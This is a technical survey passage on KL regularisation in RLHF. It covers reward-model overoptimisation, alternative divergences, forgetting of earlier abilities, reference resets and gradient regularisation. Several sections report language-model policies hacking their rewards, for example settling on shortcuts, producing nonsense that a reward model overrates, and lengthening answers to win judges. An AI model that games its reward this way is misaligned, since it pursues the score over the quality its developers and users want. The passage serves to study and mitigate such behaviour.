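Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, studied this in maths training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, until its accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, a competition, peaked and began to fall. The training reward was still rising. They went back to the best checkpoint and continued with different values of β, measuring the penalty from that checkpoint:

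| β | Accuracy on the competition problems |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fell at once |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | Rose briefly or held, then fell |
| 1 | Stable, but did not improve |

Huang and colleagues also measured the divergence in both directions after 100 steps. A larger β sharply reduced the reverse KL, but the forward KL, which is large when the policy drops responses, fell much more slowly as β increased. They conclude that the policy had settled on a few shortcuts that the checkpoint already used and had abandoned solutions that generalise better. The KL penalty does little to discourage those shortcuts, because they were already likely under the checkpoint.

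A rule checked the answers in both training and testing, so the policy was overfitting to its training problems, not exploiting a flawed reward model. The reference was also a trained checkpoint, and performance deteriorated quickly when the team tied the policy to the untrained model instead. The result shows that a policy can suffer a harmful loss of variety even when the reverse KL is small, but not how often this happens with human-feedback rewards.

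As a remedy, they add one correct solution written by the reference model to the group that the policy learns from for each problem, which gives the policy examples of what it might forget. They also compute the probability ratio for a mixture of the policy and the reference, which allows larger steps for tokens that the reference considers likely. The first change alone prevented the decline in accuracy, while the second alone raised the peak but did not prevent a later decline. With both changes, accuracy on the competition rose from 37.1% at the earlier peak to 43.0%, and for an 8-billion-parameter model it rose from 37.0% to 48.1%. These figures are inflated because the team used scores on the same competition to choose checkpoints, but scores on two other sets of competition problems also improved.

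The direction of the KL is only part of the explanation. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that the best policy for the penalised objective can itself be narrow, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the pressure to narrow to the maximisation of expected reward, which the penalty merely opposes. Switching to a forward-KL penalty would weaken this pressure without removing it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives how large a reward advantage one strategy needs before it takes over under a forward penalty. For a strategy that starts at 10%, the comparison with the reverse penalty is:

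| Share of all responses | Advantage needed, reverse KL | Advantage needed, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.4β | about 9β |
| 99% | 6.8β | about 90β |

Reasoning training often uses a β of around 0.001. At that value, an advantage of 0.09 points is enough for a 99% share, even with the forward penalty.

### Other measures of distance

Since KL divergence barely notices some harmful changes, researchers have tried other measures. A popular candidate is the chi-squared divergence,

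$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1$$

It averages the probability ratio itself, where KL averages the ratio's logarithm. A response that has become 1,000 times as likely counts as 1,000 instead of 6.9. The measures rank two of the changes above quite differently:

| Measure | One response goes from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Policy drops half of the original's responses |
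|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (RLHF's penalty) | 0.006 | 0.69 |
| Forward KL | 0.001 | Infinite |
| Chi-squared | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total variation | 0.001 | 0.5 |

Forward KL penalises dropping responses the most, but it penalises boosting one even less than reverse KL does. Limiting total variation creates a worse problem. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely, even if the original model imitates trusted people perfectly.

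Chi-squared gives a direct limit on the proxy reward. If rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$ under the original model, no policy can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, extend this to a guarantee about the true reward. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of $r$ on the original model's behaviour, and measure gains in standard deviations:

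$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. A proxy gain below 0.6 does not guarantee any true gain, because the policy has moved too far for the reward it gained. A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, also notes.

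The guarantee depends on knowing the correlation $r$, which is hard to estimate when errors are rare. In the one-in-a-million example, a single overrated response accounts for almost all of the proxy's variance, so the true correlation is close to zero. A sample of 10,000 responses would almost certainly miss that response and could give an estimate of 0.8.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in RLHF with a large reward model as the true reward. They ran each version with five random seeds and report the median at its best coefficient:

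| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Original model | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

Using a penalty mattered far more than the choice of penalty. The chi-squared runs varied less across seeds, but their advantage of 0.13 is only half the standard deviation of the KL runs.

A bigger difference appeared when the policy acted repeatedly on a changing environment. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, insulin doses only slightly smaller than the original policy's eventually pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the doses, with either divergence, left the true reward slightly below the original policy's. The true reward rose by about a third when the penalty instead applied to changes in the combinations of glucose level and dose that the policy reached. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot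 that gives one answer, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

Zhang and colleagues use Rényi divergence, a family of measures that gives KL at order 1 and $\ln(1+\chi^2)$ at order 2. They prove that above order 1, a fixed limit on the divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising each score to a power. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, so the best-scoring responses dominate training even though the ranking stays the same.

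With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With a Rényi divergence penalty of order 2 to 10, it rose and levelled off. The same contrast appeared in a second test, where the policy learned to produce nonsense that a public reward model overrated. But every run used β = 1, and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the higher orders also penalized any given policy more strongly, which may explain some of their benefit.

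These alternatives haven't replaced KL. Lambert observes that many other regularisation techniques appear in one paper but aren't used in the next model from the same line of research.

### Correcting the reward instead

Penalizing distance from the original model does not correct the reward model's mistakes. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that such limits can suppress valuable improvements and "hide the deeper question of what objective should be optimized". In the earlier three-response example, the best possible β gave a true reward of 0.37, while a corrected reward model would have led to the helpful answer every time, for a true reward of 1.

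The simplest correction is to cap the reward for each response. With a cap of 10, the one-in-a-million response would add only 0.01 to the mean reward instead of 10. If rewards span $B$ points, a policy can gain at most $B\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a tiny divergence can't produce a huge gain. Capping removes catastrophic Goodhart but not ordinary overoptimization. The invented answer in the three-response example scored only 3 and still dominated at a small β. Capping can also introduce an error where extreme outcomes are real. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, which would ignore enormous losses if its reward treated them like moderate ones.

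Developers can also improve the reward model with new comparisons, or train several reward models and combine their scores, but both take extra data or computation. Wang and colleagues instead adjust the scores during training to allow for mistakes. They assume the scores for a prompt could be wrong by a total of $\delta$ points. They then look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the policy's reward and the best reward any policy could have earned under the same mistaken scores. In practice, this amounts to a bonus for high-scoring responses that the policy rarely gives, so training spreads probability over several good responses.

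In the experiments, the peak score from a held-out gold reward model was 1.43 with this method, 1.27 with GRPO and 1.20 with PPO. A standard robust method, which maximizes the lowest possible reward, reached only 0.79, apparently because it was too cautious. The new method's objective has no KL penalty, but the program uses the measured divergence to set $\delta$.

The correction still relies on the reward model's ranking. In the three-response example, an allowance of 1 point would leave all the probability on the invented answer, because it leads the helpful one by 2 points. An allowance of 4 points would give the invented answer 75% and the helpful one 25%. The ideal solution also ignores how often the original model gave each response, which was the only evidence the KL penalty used against the invented answer.

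## Does staying close preserve what the model already knew?

The remaining reason for tying the policy to the original model is to preserve abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Training can damage these abilities because a language model uses the same weights for everything it does. A gradient step that improves its answers to customers also slightly changes how it translates French. If the translations get worse, the reward stays the same, so training on the reward alone won't correct them. Researchers have studied this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in neural networks since 1989.

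### What InstructGPT lost

PPO made GPT-3 more helpful but lowered its scores on several public benchmarks, a cost that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
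| DROP (the same, with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The PPO model had a KL penalty, with β at 0.02, and learned only from its own responses. It still scored 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuAD. Reinforcement learning was not the only cause of the losses, since the supervised model was already about five points down on translation and HellaSwag. (PPO started from a slightly different supervised model, so the columns are not exact successive stages.)

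The last column shows the team's remedy, PPO-ptx, which keeps training on some of GPT-3's original data during reinforcement learning. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

The first part is the usual reward minus the KL penalty. The second raises the probability of text $z$ from the pretraining data, with a weight γ of 27.8 (unrelated to the discount factor). For every response in a batch, the program also processes eight pieces of pretraining text and adds the gradients from the two parts together. This doubled the training time.

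PPO-ptx recovered most of the losses, and contractors liked its answers about as much as plain PPO's. It slowed the forgetting but did not stop it. When the team trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its scores on SQuAD and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested a stronger KL penalty, which would have been simpler than adding a pretraining term. They trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model without the pretraining term and raised β as far as 2.0, 100 times the normal value, measuring KL divergence from GPT-3 itself. Scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward dropped significantly. With the pretraining term, setting its weight, γ, to 20 or more was enough to restore the scores at this size. In the final models, the SQuAD score was 58.9 for GPT-3, 48.1 for PPO and 58.3 for PPO-ptx.

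The likely explanation is that the KL penalty compares the two models only on responses to customers' prompts, so a policy can match GPT-3 there and still become worse at translation. The pretraining term covers a wide range of text. Like supervised fine-tuning, it also minimises a forward KL, which penalises lost behaviour more heavily than the KL penalty does. The experiment doesn't show which difference mattered more.

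### Forgetting and distance on the new task

Later experiments with verifiable rewards showed much less forgetting, even with no KL penalty. In *RL's Razor* (2025; ICLR 2026), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use. They trained some copies with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and others with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts, using answers written by stronger models for the maths and science questions. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested each on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge and coding.

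With GRPO, performance on the unrelated benchmarks stayed almost unchanged as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only with a loss of old abilities, most steeply in maths. A drop on a benchmark can reflect a change of format instead of a lost ability, so the team also compared how the models internally represented random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change from the original, the GRPO model scored 0.94 and the supervised one 0.56.

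The amount of forgetting tracked a single quantity, the forward KL divergence from the original model on the new task's prompts:

$$\text{forgetting} \approx f\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]\Big)$$

A curve of this kind explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96) in a small, three-layer image classifier. Lambert quotes this figure in his textbook, but the R² for the language models was 0.71, which is still strong, though much looser.

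Shenfeld and colleagues used the classifier because they could train it hundreds of times. It first learned two jobs, recognising items of clothing and telling even digits from odd ones. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Other candidate predictors did worse:

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL (the direction of RLHF's penalty) | 0.93 |
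| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

In the digit task, any even digit counts as a correct answer to an image of an even digit, so a model can reach perfect accuracy in many ways. Suppose the network starts by giving each even digit 18% and each odd digit 2%. Giving each even digit 20% would make it perfect, at a reverse KL of only 0.11 nats. Answering "0" every time would be just as accurate, but at a reverse KL of 1.7 nats. When the network was trained with supervised labels chosen to keep it as close as possible to where it began, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. The harm therefore comes from training on answers that move the model further than the task requires, not from supervised training itself.

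### Why reinforcement learning stays closer

GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in at least two ways. It is on-policy, meaning that it trains on responses from the current policy, and it also learns from wrong answers by making them less likely. To find out which mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions:

| Source of the responses | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
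|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Other models | Supervised fine-tuning: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

The results differ between the rows but hardly between the columns, so the difference comes from on-policy data. The two on-policy methods also reached the same accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence from the original model.

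A policy that trains on its own correct answers becomes more likely to give answers it already sometimes gives. The paper proves that, with a right-or-wrong reward, this process ends at the successful policy closest to the starting one. In the digit example, that is the policy that gives each even digit a 20% probability. The proof assumes a convex family of policies, which neural networks generally don't form, so for language models it explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result. Shenfeld and colleagues also don't explain why moving further from the starting policy on a new task should damage performance on old ones.

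Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion about on-policy data with four Llama and Qwen models. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, these are the gains on the task it trained on and the average losses on other tasks, in percentage points:

| Training task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
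| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The samples have to be fairly recent. Supervised training on correct answers from the original model, collected once at the start, still caused severe forgetting. Collecting new samples at the start of each pass through the data avoided most of it, and this takes much less compute than sampling at every step.

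The result is surprising because reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL, which tends to abandon some kinds of response. Chen and colleagues explain it with a toy model. If a policy has a single peak, training with reverse KL moves the whole peak to the new task and causes slightly more forgetting than forward KL. If the policy has one peak for old knowledge and another near the new task, training with reverse KL can move the second without moving the first. When they put the new task further away, the reverse-KL policy began to forget as well.

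Their data only partly support the link between forgetting and KL divergence, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. One GRPO run ended 71 nats from its starting point and lost nothing on other tasks, while a supervised run only 3 nats away lost 14 points. These runs involved different models and tasks, and the team estimated each divergence from just 100 examples, but KL divergence alone is evidently a poor guide to how much a model has forgotten.

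Supervised training can even destroy a skill closely related to the one it teaches. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to navigate city streets from text, using compass directions such as "north". They then tested it with relative directions such as "left". The starting model chose the correct step 80.8% of the time. PPO raised this to 91.8%, and supervised training cut it to 1.3%. In a card game where the value of face cards changed after training, PPO raised success from 11.5% to 15.0% and supervised training lowered it to 3.4%. These experiments compare whole methods, so they don't isolate the effect of on-policy data.

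### Challenges to the on-policy explanation

The comparisons above change several things at once, including who writes the answers and what those answers are. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, separated these factors by training small models to imitate a larger teacher. Either the student or the teacher wrote the text, and in both cases the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. Who wrote the text made little difference to forgetting, but the learning rate made a large difference. At the lower rate, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, and at a rate five times higher they fell by 11 to 14 points.

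This weakens the claim that on-policy data protects a model regardless of the training method. It fits better with the idea that forgetting depends on which policy the model ends up with. In imitation, both versions train the model to match the same teacher, whereas reinforcement learning can arrive at whichever successful policy is closest to the original model. The learning rate is unlikely to explain all of the earlier results, since Shenfeld and colleagues tried several rates for each method. Chen and colleagues also tried a smaller rate for supervised training, and the model forgot less but did not reach the same performance on the new task.

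*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) makes a similar point about self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own samples but imitates a copy of itself that has seen extra information. Its theorem shows that imitating this copy moves the model further from the original than is necessary to reach the same success rate. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models drifted almost equally far from the original, by a measure other than KL, but one kept 95% of its earlier performance and the other 83%.

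### What does an explicit penalty add?

The KL penalty did very little to preserve what the model already knew in Chen and colleagues' experiments. They ran GRPO with the penalty's weight, β, at 0.05 and at zero, and the balance between learning and forgetting was similar in every case except Llama models trained to follow instructions. The penalty doesn't reliably prevent forgetting in supervised training either. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) added a reverse-KL penalty to the supervised training of an 8-billion-parameter model. A weak penalty left forgetting essentially unchanged, and a stronger one could reduce learning without restoring the lost abilities.

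On-policy training can still cause forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence, from medical questions to financial charts. Reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting of the earlier tasks. GRPO's KL penalty did not prevent this and made the new tasks harder to learn.

Their explanation also fits the InstructGPT result. The earlier limit on how much the average reward can change, $B\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ for rewards spanning $B$ points, applies to an old task only if the KL is measured on that task's prompts. A KL of 0.02 nats per response on those prompts would limit the drop in average reward to a tenth of the range. The same KL on the new task's prompts doesn't limit the drop on the old task unless the two tasks are very similar. Old prompts are often unavailable, so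 the team instead penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. This consistently reduced forgetting in their tests.

The case for the penalty is stronger when the reward comes from a learned model. A right-or-wrong reward stops changing the policy once all its answers are correct. With a reward model, some other response can usually score a little higher, so the policy keeps drifting, as it did in Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty. On-policy sampling slows this drift but doesn't stop it. The continued drift may partly explain why InstructGPT lost so much more than the models in the 2025 experiments, though it also differed from them in size, data and tests. A penalty can limit the total drift on the training prompts, but to protect a particular ability, it seems safer to also train on text that uses it, as PPO-ptx does.

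Later fine-tuning can also erode abilities that RLHF taught. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned RLHF-trained models on school maths problems. Their safety and helpfulness scores fell as the KL divergence from the RLHF model grew, though larger models held up better.

### Confidence and variety

Benchmark scores measure only the loss of abilities. A model's confidence can also become a less accurate guide to whether its answers are right, and its range of answers can narrow even if it keeps its abilities.

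A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test this directly, but one of their experiments bears on it. They asked the 175-billion-parameter models questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common myths, with and without an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain:

| Model | False answers: without → with the instruction | True and informative answers: without → with |
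|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 72% → 56% | 25% → 24% |
| PPO | 25% → 6% | 75% → 59% |
| PPO-ptx | 29% → 39% | 69% → 32% |

The instruction made the PPO model much more reliable, but the model withheld many answers that it would otherwise have got right. PPO-ptx did worse on both counts, even though it had recovered most of its benchmark scores. So preserving an ability doesn't ensure that a model will use it when it should. The test covers only what the models wrote, and their internal probabilities may be better or worse calibrated. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged on simple questions, perhaps because they had told contractors to reward humility.

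The same paper includes a narrow measurement of variety. Each test item was a pair of sentences that differed only in a pronoun, such as a mechanic telling a customer that "he" or "she" had finished a repair. The team measured the entropy of the model's choice, which is 1 bit if both sentences are equally likely. It was 0.74 for GPT-3, 0.50 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.62 for PPO and 0.74 for PPO-ptx. For a single pair, 0.74 bits corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21, and 0.62 bits to about 85 to 15. Supervised fine-tuning narrowed the choice more than PPO did, and the pretraining text used in PPO-ptx restored it to GPT-3's level. Variety in a choice between two pronouns is very different from variety across whole essays or solutions, where the optimal policy can itself be narrow, as described earlier.

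### Keeping the original model's faults

A method that preserves the original model's behaviour also preserves its mistakes. On TruthfulQA without the extra instruction, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave truthful answers 31% of the time. PPO raised this to 55%, but PPO-ptx reached only 30%, so training on pretraining text apparently cancelled the improvement. Web text repeats many of the myths that the benchmark covers, and the extra term in PPO-ptx rewards the model for predicting that text. The difference was much smaller at 175 billion parameters, where PPO scored 76% and PPO-ptx scored 71%.

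The KL penalty has a similar drawback. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimal policy described earlier multiplies the original odds of being correct by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the original model is right 10% of the time and β is 0.2, the odds rise from 1:9 to about 16:1. The policy is still wrong 6% of the time, because removing the last errors would add more penalty than reward. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that forward and reverse KL penalties both leave some errors whenever the original model is imperfect. It proposes penalising only changes in the mix of correct answers. The policy then keeps the original model's different correct answers and can drop its wrong ones without penalty.

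## How tight should the tie be, and when can it be dropped?

A smaller β lets the policy earn more reward but also exploit more of the reward model's mistakes. No theory gives the right value in advance, so developers usually train a policy at each of several values and compare the results. Some developers now leave the penalty out, mostly when a rule or test supplies the reward.

### Choosing β

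Most of the human-feedback runs described so far used a β between 0.02 and 0.1, and later projects stayed in that range. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) used 0.02 to train a 7-billion-parameter assistant. For PPO, He and colleagues tried five values from 0.01 to 0.1 and chose 0.03. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tuned β for each model size and found 0.1 best for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

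| Run | β | What gives the score | Where the penalty goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | 0.05 to 0.10 | Reward model | Reward |
| InstructGPT | 0.02 | Reward model | Reward |
| Sun and colleagues, assistant | 0.02 | Reward model | Reward |
| He and colleagues, dialogue | 0.03 | Language model that rates answers from 1 to 10 | Reward |
| Ackermann and colleagues, assistant | 0.1 | Reward model | Loss |

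These similar values of β can have different effects, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. The formula for the optimal policy contains β only in the fraction $r/\beta$, so a second reward model that ranks every response the same way but spreads its scores twice as far apart needs twice the β to lead to the same policy. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimal policy lies $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$ nats from the original model. At β = 0.1, that is 12.5 nats if $\sigma$ is 0.5, 50 nats if it is 1 and 200 nats if it is 2.

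Unscaled ratings from 1 to 10 are an extreme case. At β = 0.03, one extra point for an answer multiplies its optimal odds against another answer by about 300 trillion. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation puts β on a common scale, but only some programs do this. The same β also gives a penalty a different strength in the loss than in the reward.

The divergence a run reaches is easier to compare. Sun and colleagues got their best win rates at 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token, or 10 to 24 nats for a 200-token answer. Stiennon and colleagues' final policies ended 14 and 18 nats from the original. These values are about as close together as we would expect if the useful budget grew with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but three or four runs are too few to establish a rule.

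Ziegler and colleagues' adaptive controller lets a developer set the divergence directly, but it is no longer popular. Lambert writes in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that developers went back to a small fixed β, or to no penalty in many reasoning recipes. The open-instruct training library, for example, uses a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss.

### Training only small adapters

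Sun and colleagues found that the penalty made little difference when they trained only a small set of added weights. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \Big(W + \frac{\alpha}{k}BA\Big)h_{\text{in}}$$

Here $k$ is the rank of the added matrices and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. With rank 8, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers gets only 65,536 trainable ones, or 0.4% as many. The team added adapters only to the attention layers, so PPO trained about 0.2% of the model. It then compared each version's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, using a pool of language models as judges:

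| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised model | 37.0% |
| PPO on all weights, KL penalty | 46.7% |
| PPO on adapters, KL penalty (two estimators) | 46.7% and 47.5% |
| PPO on adapters, no penalty | 48.2% |
| PPO on adapters, Jensen–Shannon penalty | 49.8% |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages each policy's KL divergence from the midpoint between the two. The team suggests that adapters alone limit how far the policy moves, because most of the original weights can't change. It didn't have the resources to test this by running PPO on all weights without a penalty.

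Short training is another possible explanation. The scores come from step 100, about where win rates levelled off. By step 180, the divergence was six times as large without a penalty as with the standard one, though win rates were still between 47% and 49%. Adapters therefore didn't keep the policy's outputs close to the original model's. They may have kept the policy from producing the worst responses, or training may have ended before those appeared.

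A lead of a point or so in win rate may partly reflect length, because language models that act as judges often favour longer answers. When Sun and colleagues asked for biographies, the model trained without a KL penalty wrote 218 tokens on average, compared with 171 for the model trained with the penalty and 121 for the supervised model. A slightly smaller share of its factual statements was correct, 38.4% compared with 39.4% with the penalty.

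### Moving the anchor

A penalty measured from the original model becomes more restrictive as training goes on, because each useful change adds to the divergence. Reference resets relieve this by periodically copying the current policy and measuring the penalty from the copy. This returns the divergence to zero, so the policy can keep changing. ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs on reasoning tasks, introduced resets to keep the penalty from overwhelming the reward.

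In theory, resets are only a roundabout way to lower β. Suppose training reaches the optimal policy in every round. The first round gives

$$\pi^{(1)} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$$

and the second starts from that policy and multiplies by the same factor again:

$$\pi^{(2)} \propto \pi^{(1)}e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}$$

After $k$ rounds the exponent is $kr/\beta$, the same as in a single run with a penalty of $\beta/k$, so endless resets would remove the tie altogether. In the three-response example, one round at β = 1 gives the invented answer a probability of 12%. A second round raises it to 59%, the same as one run at β = 0.5, and the true reward falls below the untrained model's.

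In practice, resets did much better than this predicts. Ackermann and colleagues trained four models to summarise Reddit posts with GRPO, using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model as the true reward. They took one gradient step per batch, so clipping had no effect. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary:

| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
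|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed KL penalty | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| KL penalty with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Weakening the penalty did not reproduce the gain from resets. Five rounds with resets at β = 0.3 have the same ideal optimum as one run without resets at β = 0.06. After 1,200 steps, two such runs had roughly similar proxy rewards, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. The team also tried keeping the original reference and lowering β in stages, to β/2, then β/3 and so on, so that each stage had the same ideal optimum as the corresponding round with resets. This worked better than a fixed β but not as well as resets.

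The equivalence may not apply exactly to these runs, though. The program put the penalty in the loss, where GRPO normally uses the $k_3$ estimator. Used this way, $k_3$ gives the gradient of the opposite KL divergence, for which $k$ rounds at $\beta$ do not lead to the same policy as one run at $\beta/k$. This mismatch could explain part of the gap between theory and experiment.

### Flat and sharp optima

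Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the kind of optimum each round reaches. An optimum is flat if small changes to the policy's weights hardly lower its reward, and sharp if they lower it a lot. They argue that the reward model is often wrong at sharp optima.

The argument assumes that true quality differs little between very similar responses, so if the reward model gives two near-identical responses very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model had this kind of fault when it scored a summary higher for ending in "What should I do?"

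Suppose the true rewards of such near-identical pairs differ by at most $m$, the reward model's scores for them differ by more than a larger number $K$, and a share $p$ of the policy's response pairs are like this. The reward model's loss on the policy's responses must then exceed the lowest possible loss by at least

$$2p\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(m)\big)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model. With $m = 0.5$, $K = 3$ and $p = 10\%$, the excess is at least 0.02. A flat optimum makes such pairs rarer, which removes this source of error.

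Measurements during training fit the account. At the start of each round, the reward rose quickly and the gradient norm jumped. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness of the optimum, and the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses all fell. The next round therefore began where the reward model was more accurate. Longer rounds worked better, which also fits the account, but they required more computation.

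The proof covers policies that choose from a continuous range of actions with normally distributed noise, which is not how language models choose words. It also doesn't cover smooth mistakes, such as a steady preference for longer answers. Its assumption about true quality fails in maths, where changing one digit can make a right answer wrong.

### Penalising the gradient instead

If flat optima are the reason resets work, a program can look for them directly and drop the KL penalty. Gradient regularization subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient norm from the reward. Ackermann and colleagues estimate its effect in these steps:

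1. The program computes the gradient of the loss, $g_1$, on a batch of responses.
2. It moves the weights a small distance $\varepsilon$ along $g_1$, to a slightly worse policy.
3. It computes the gradient again there, on the same responses, which gives $g_2$.
4. It restores the weights and takes a step using $g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}(g_2 - g_1)$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength.

In a flat region $g_1$ and $g_2$ are nearly equal, and the correction disappears. If $\gamma$ equals $\varepsilon$, as in the team's maths runs, the formula reduces to $g_2$, the gradient from the slightly worse policy. The extra computation raised the time for one update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

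The team compared the methods on AlpacaFarm's general instructions. GPT-4.1 nano supplied the comparisons for the reward model and also judged the final answers:

| Training | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
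| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Resets did worse than the plain penalty for two of the three models, so their large advantage on summaries may not carry over to other tasks. Gradient regularization came first for all three models, but by small margins for the two smaller ones. When the team repeated the whole 1.5-billion-parameter pipeline with new supervised and reward models, the KL penalty's win rate ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%, a far wider range than the differences between methods. With the most accurate of the three reward models, resets had a win rate of 42.4%, compared with 40.2% for gradient regularization.

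Strong gradient regularization also lowered the reward model's loss below its value at the start of training, which neither resets nor the KL penalty did. This result supports the theory better than the measurements during resets do, because the experimenters changed the gradient penalty themselves.

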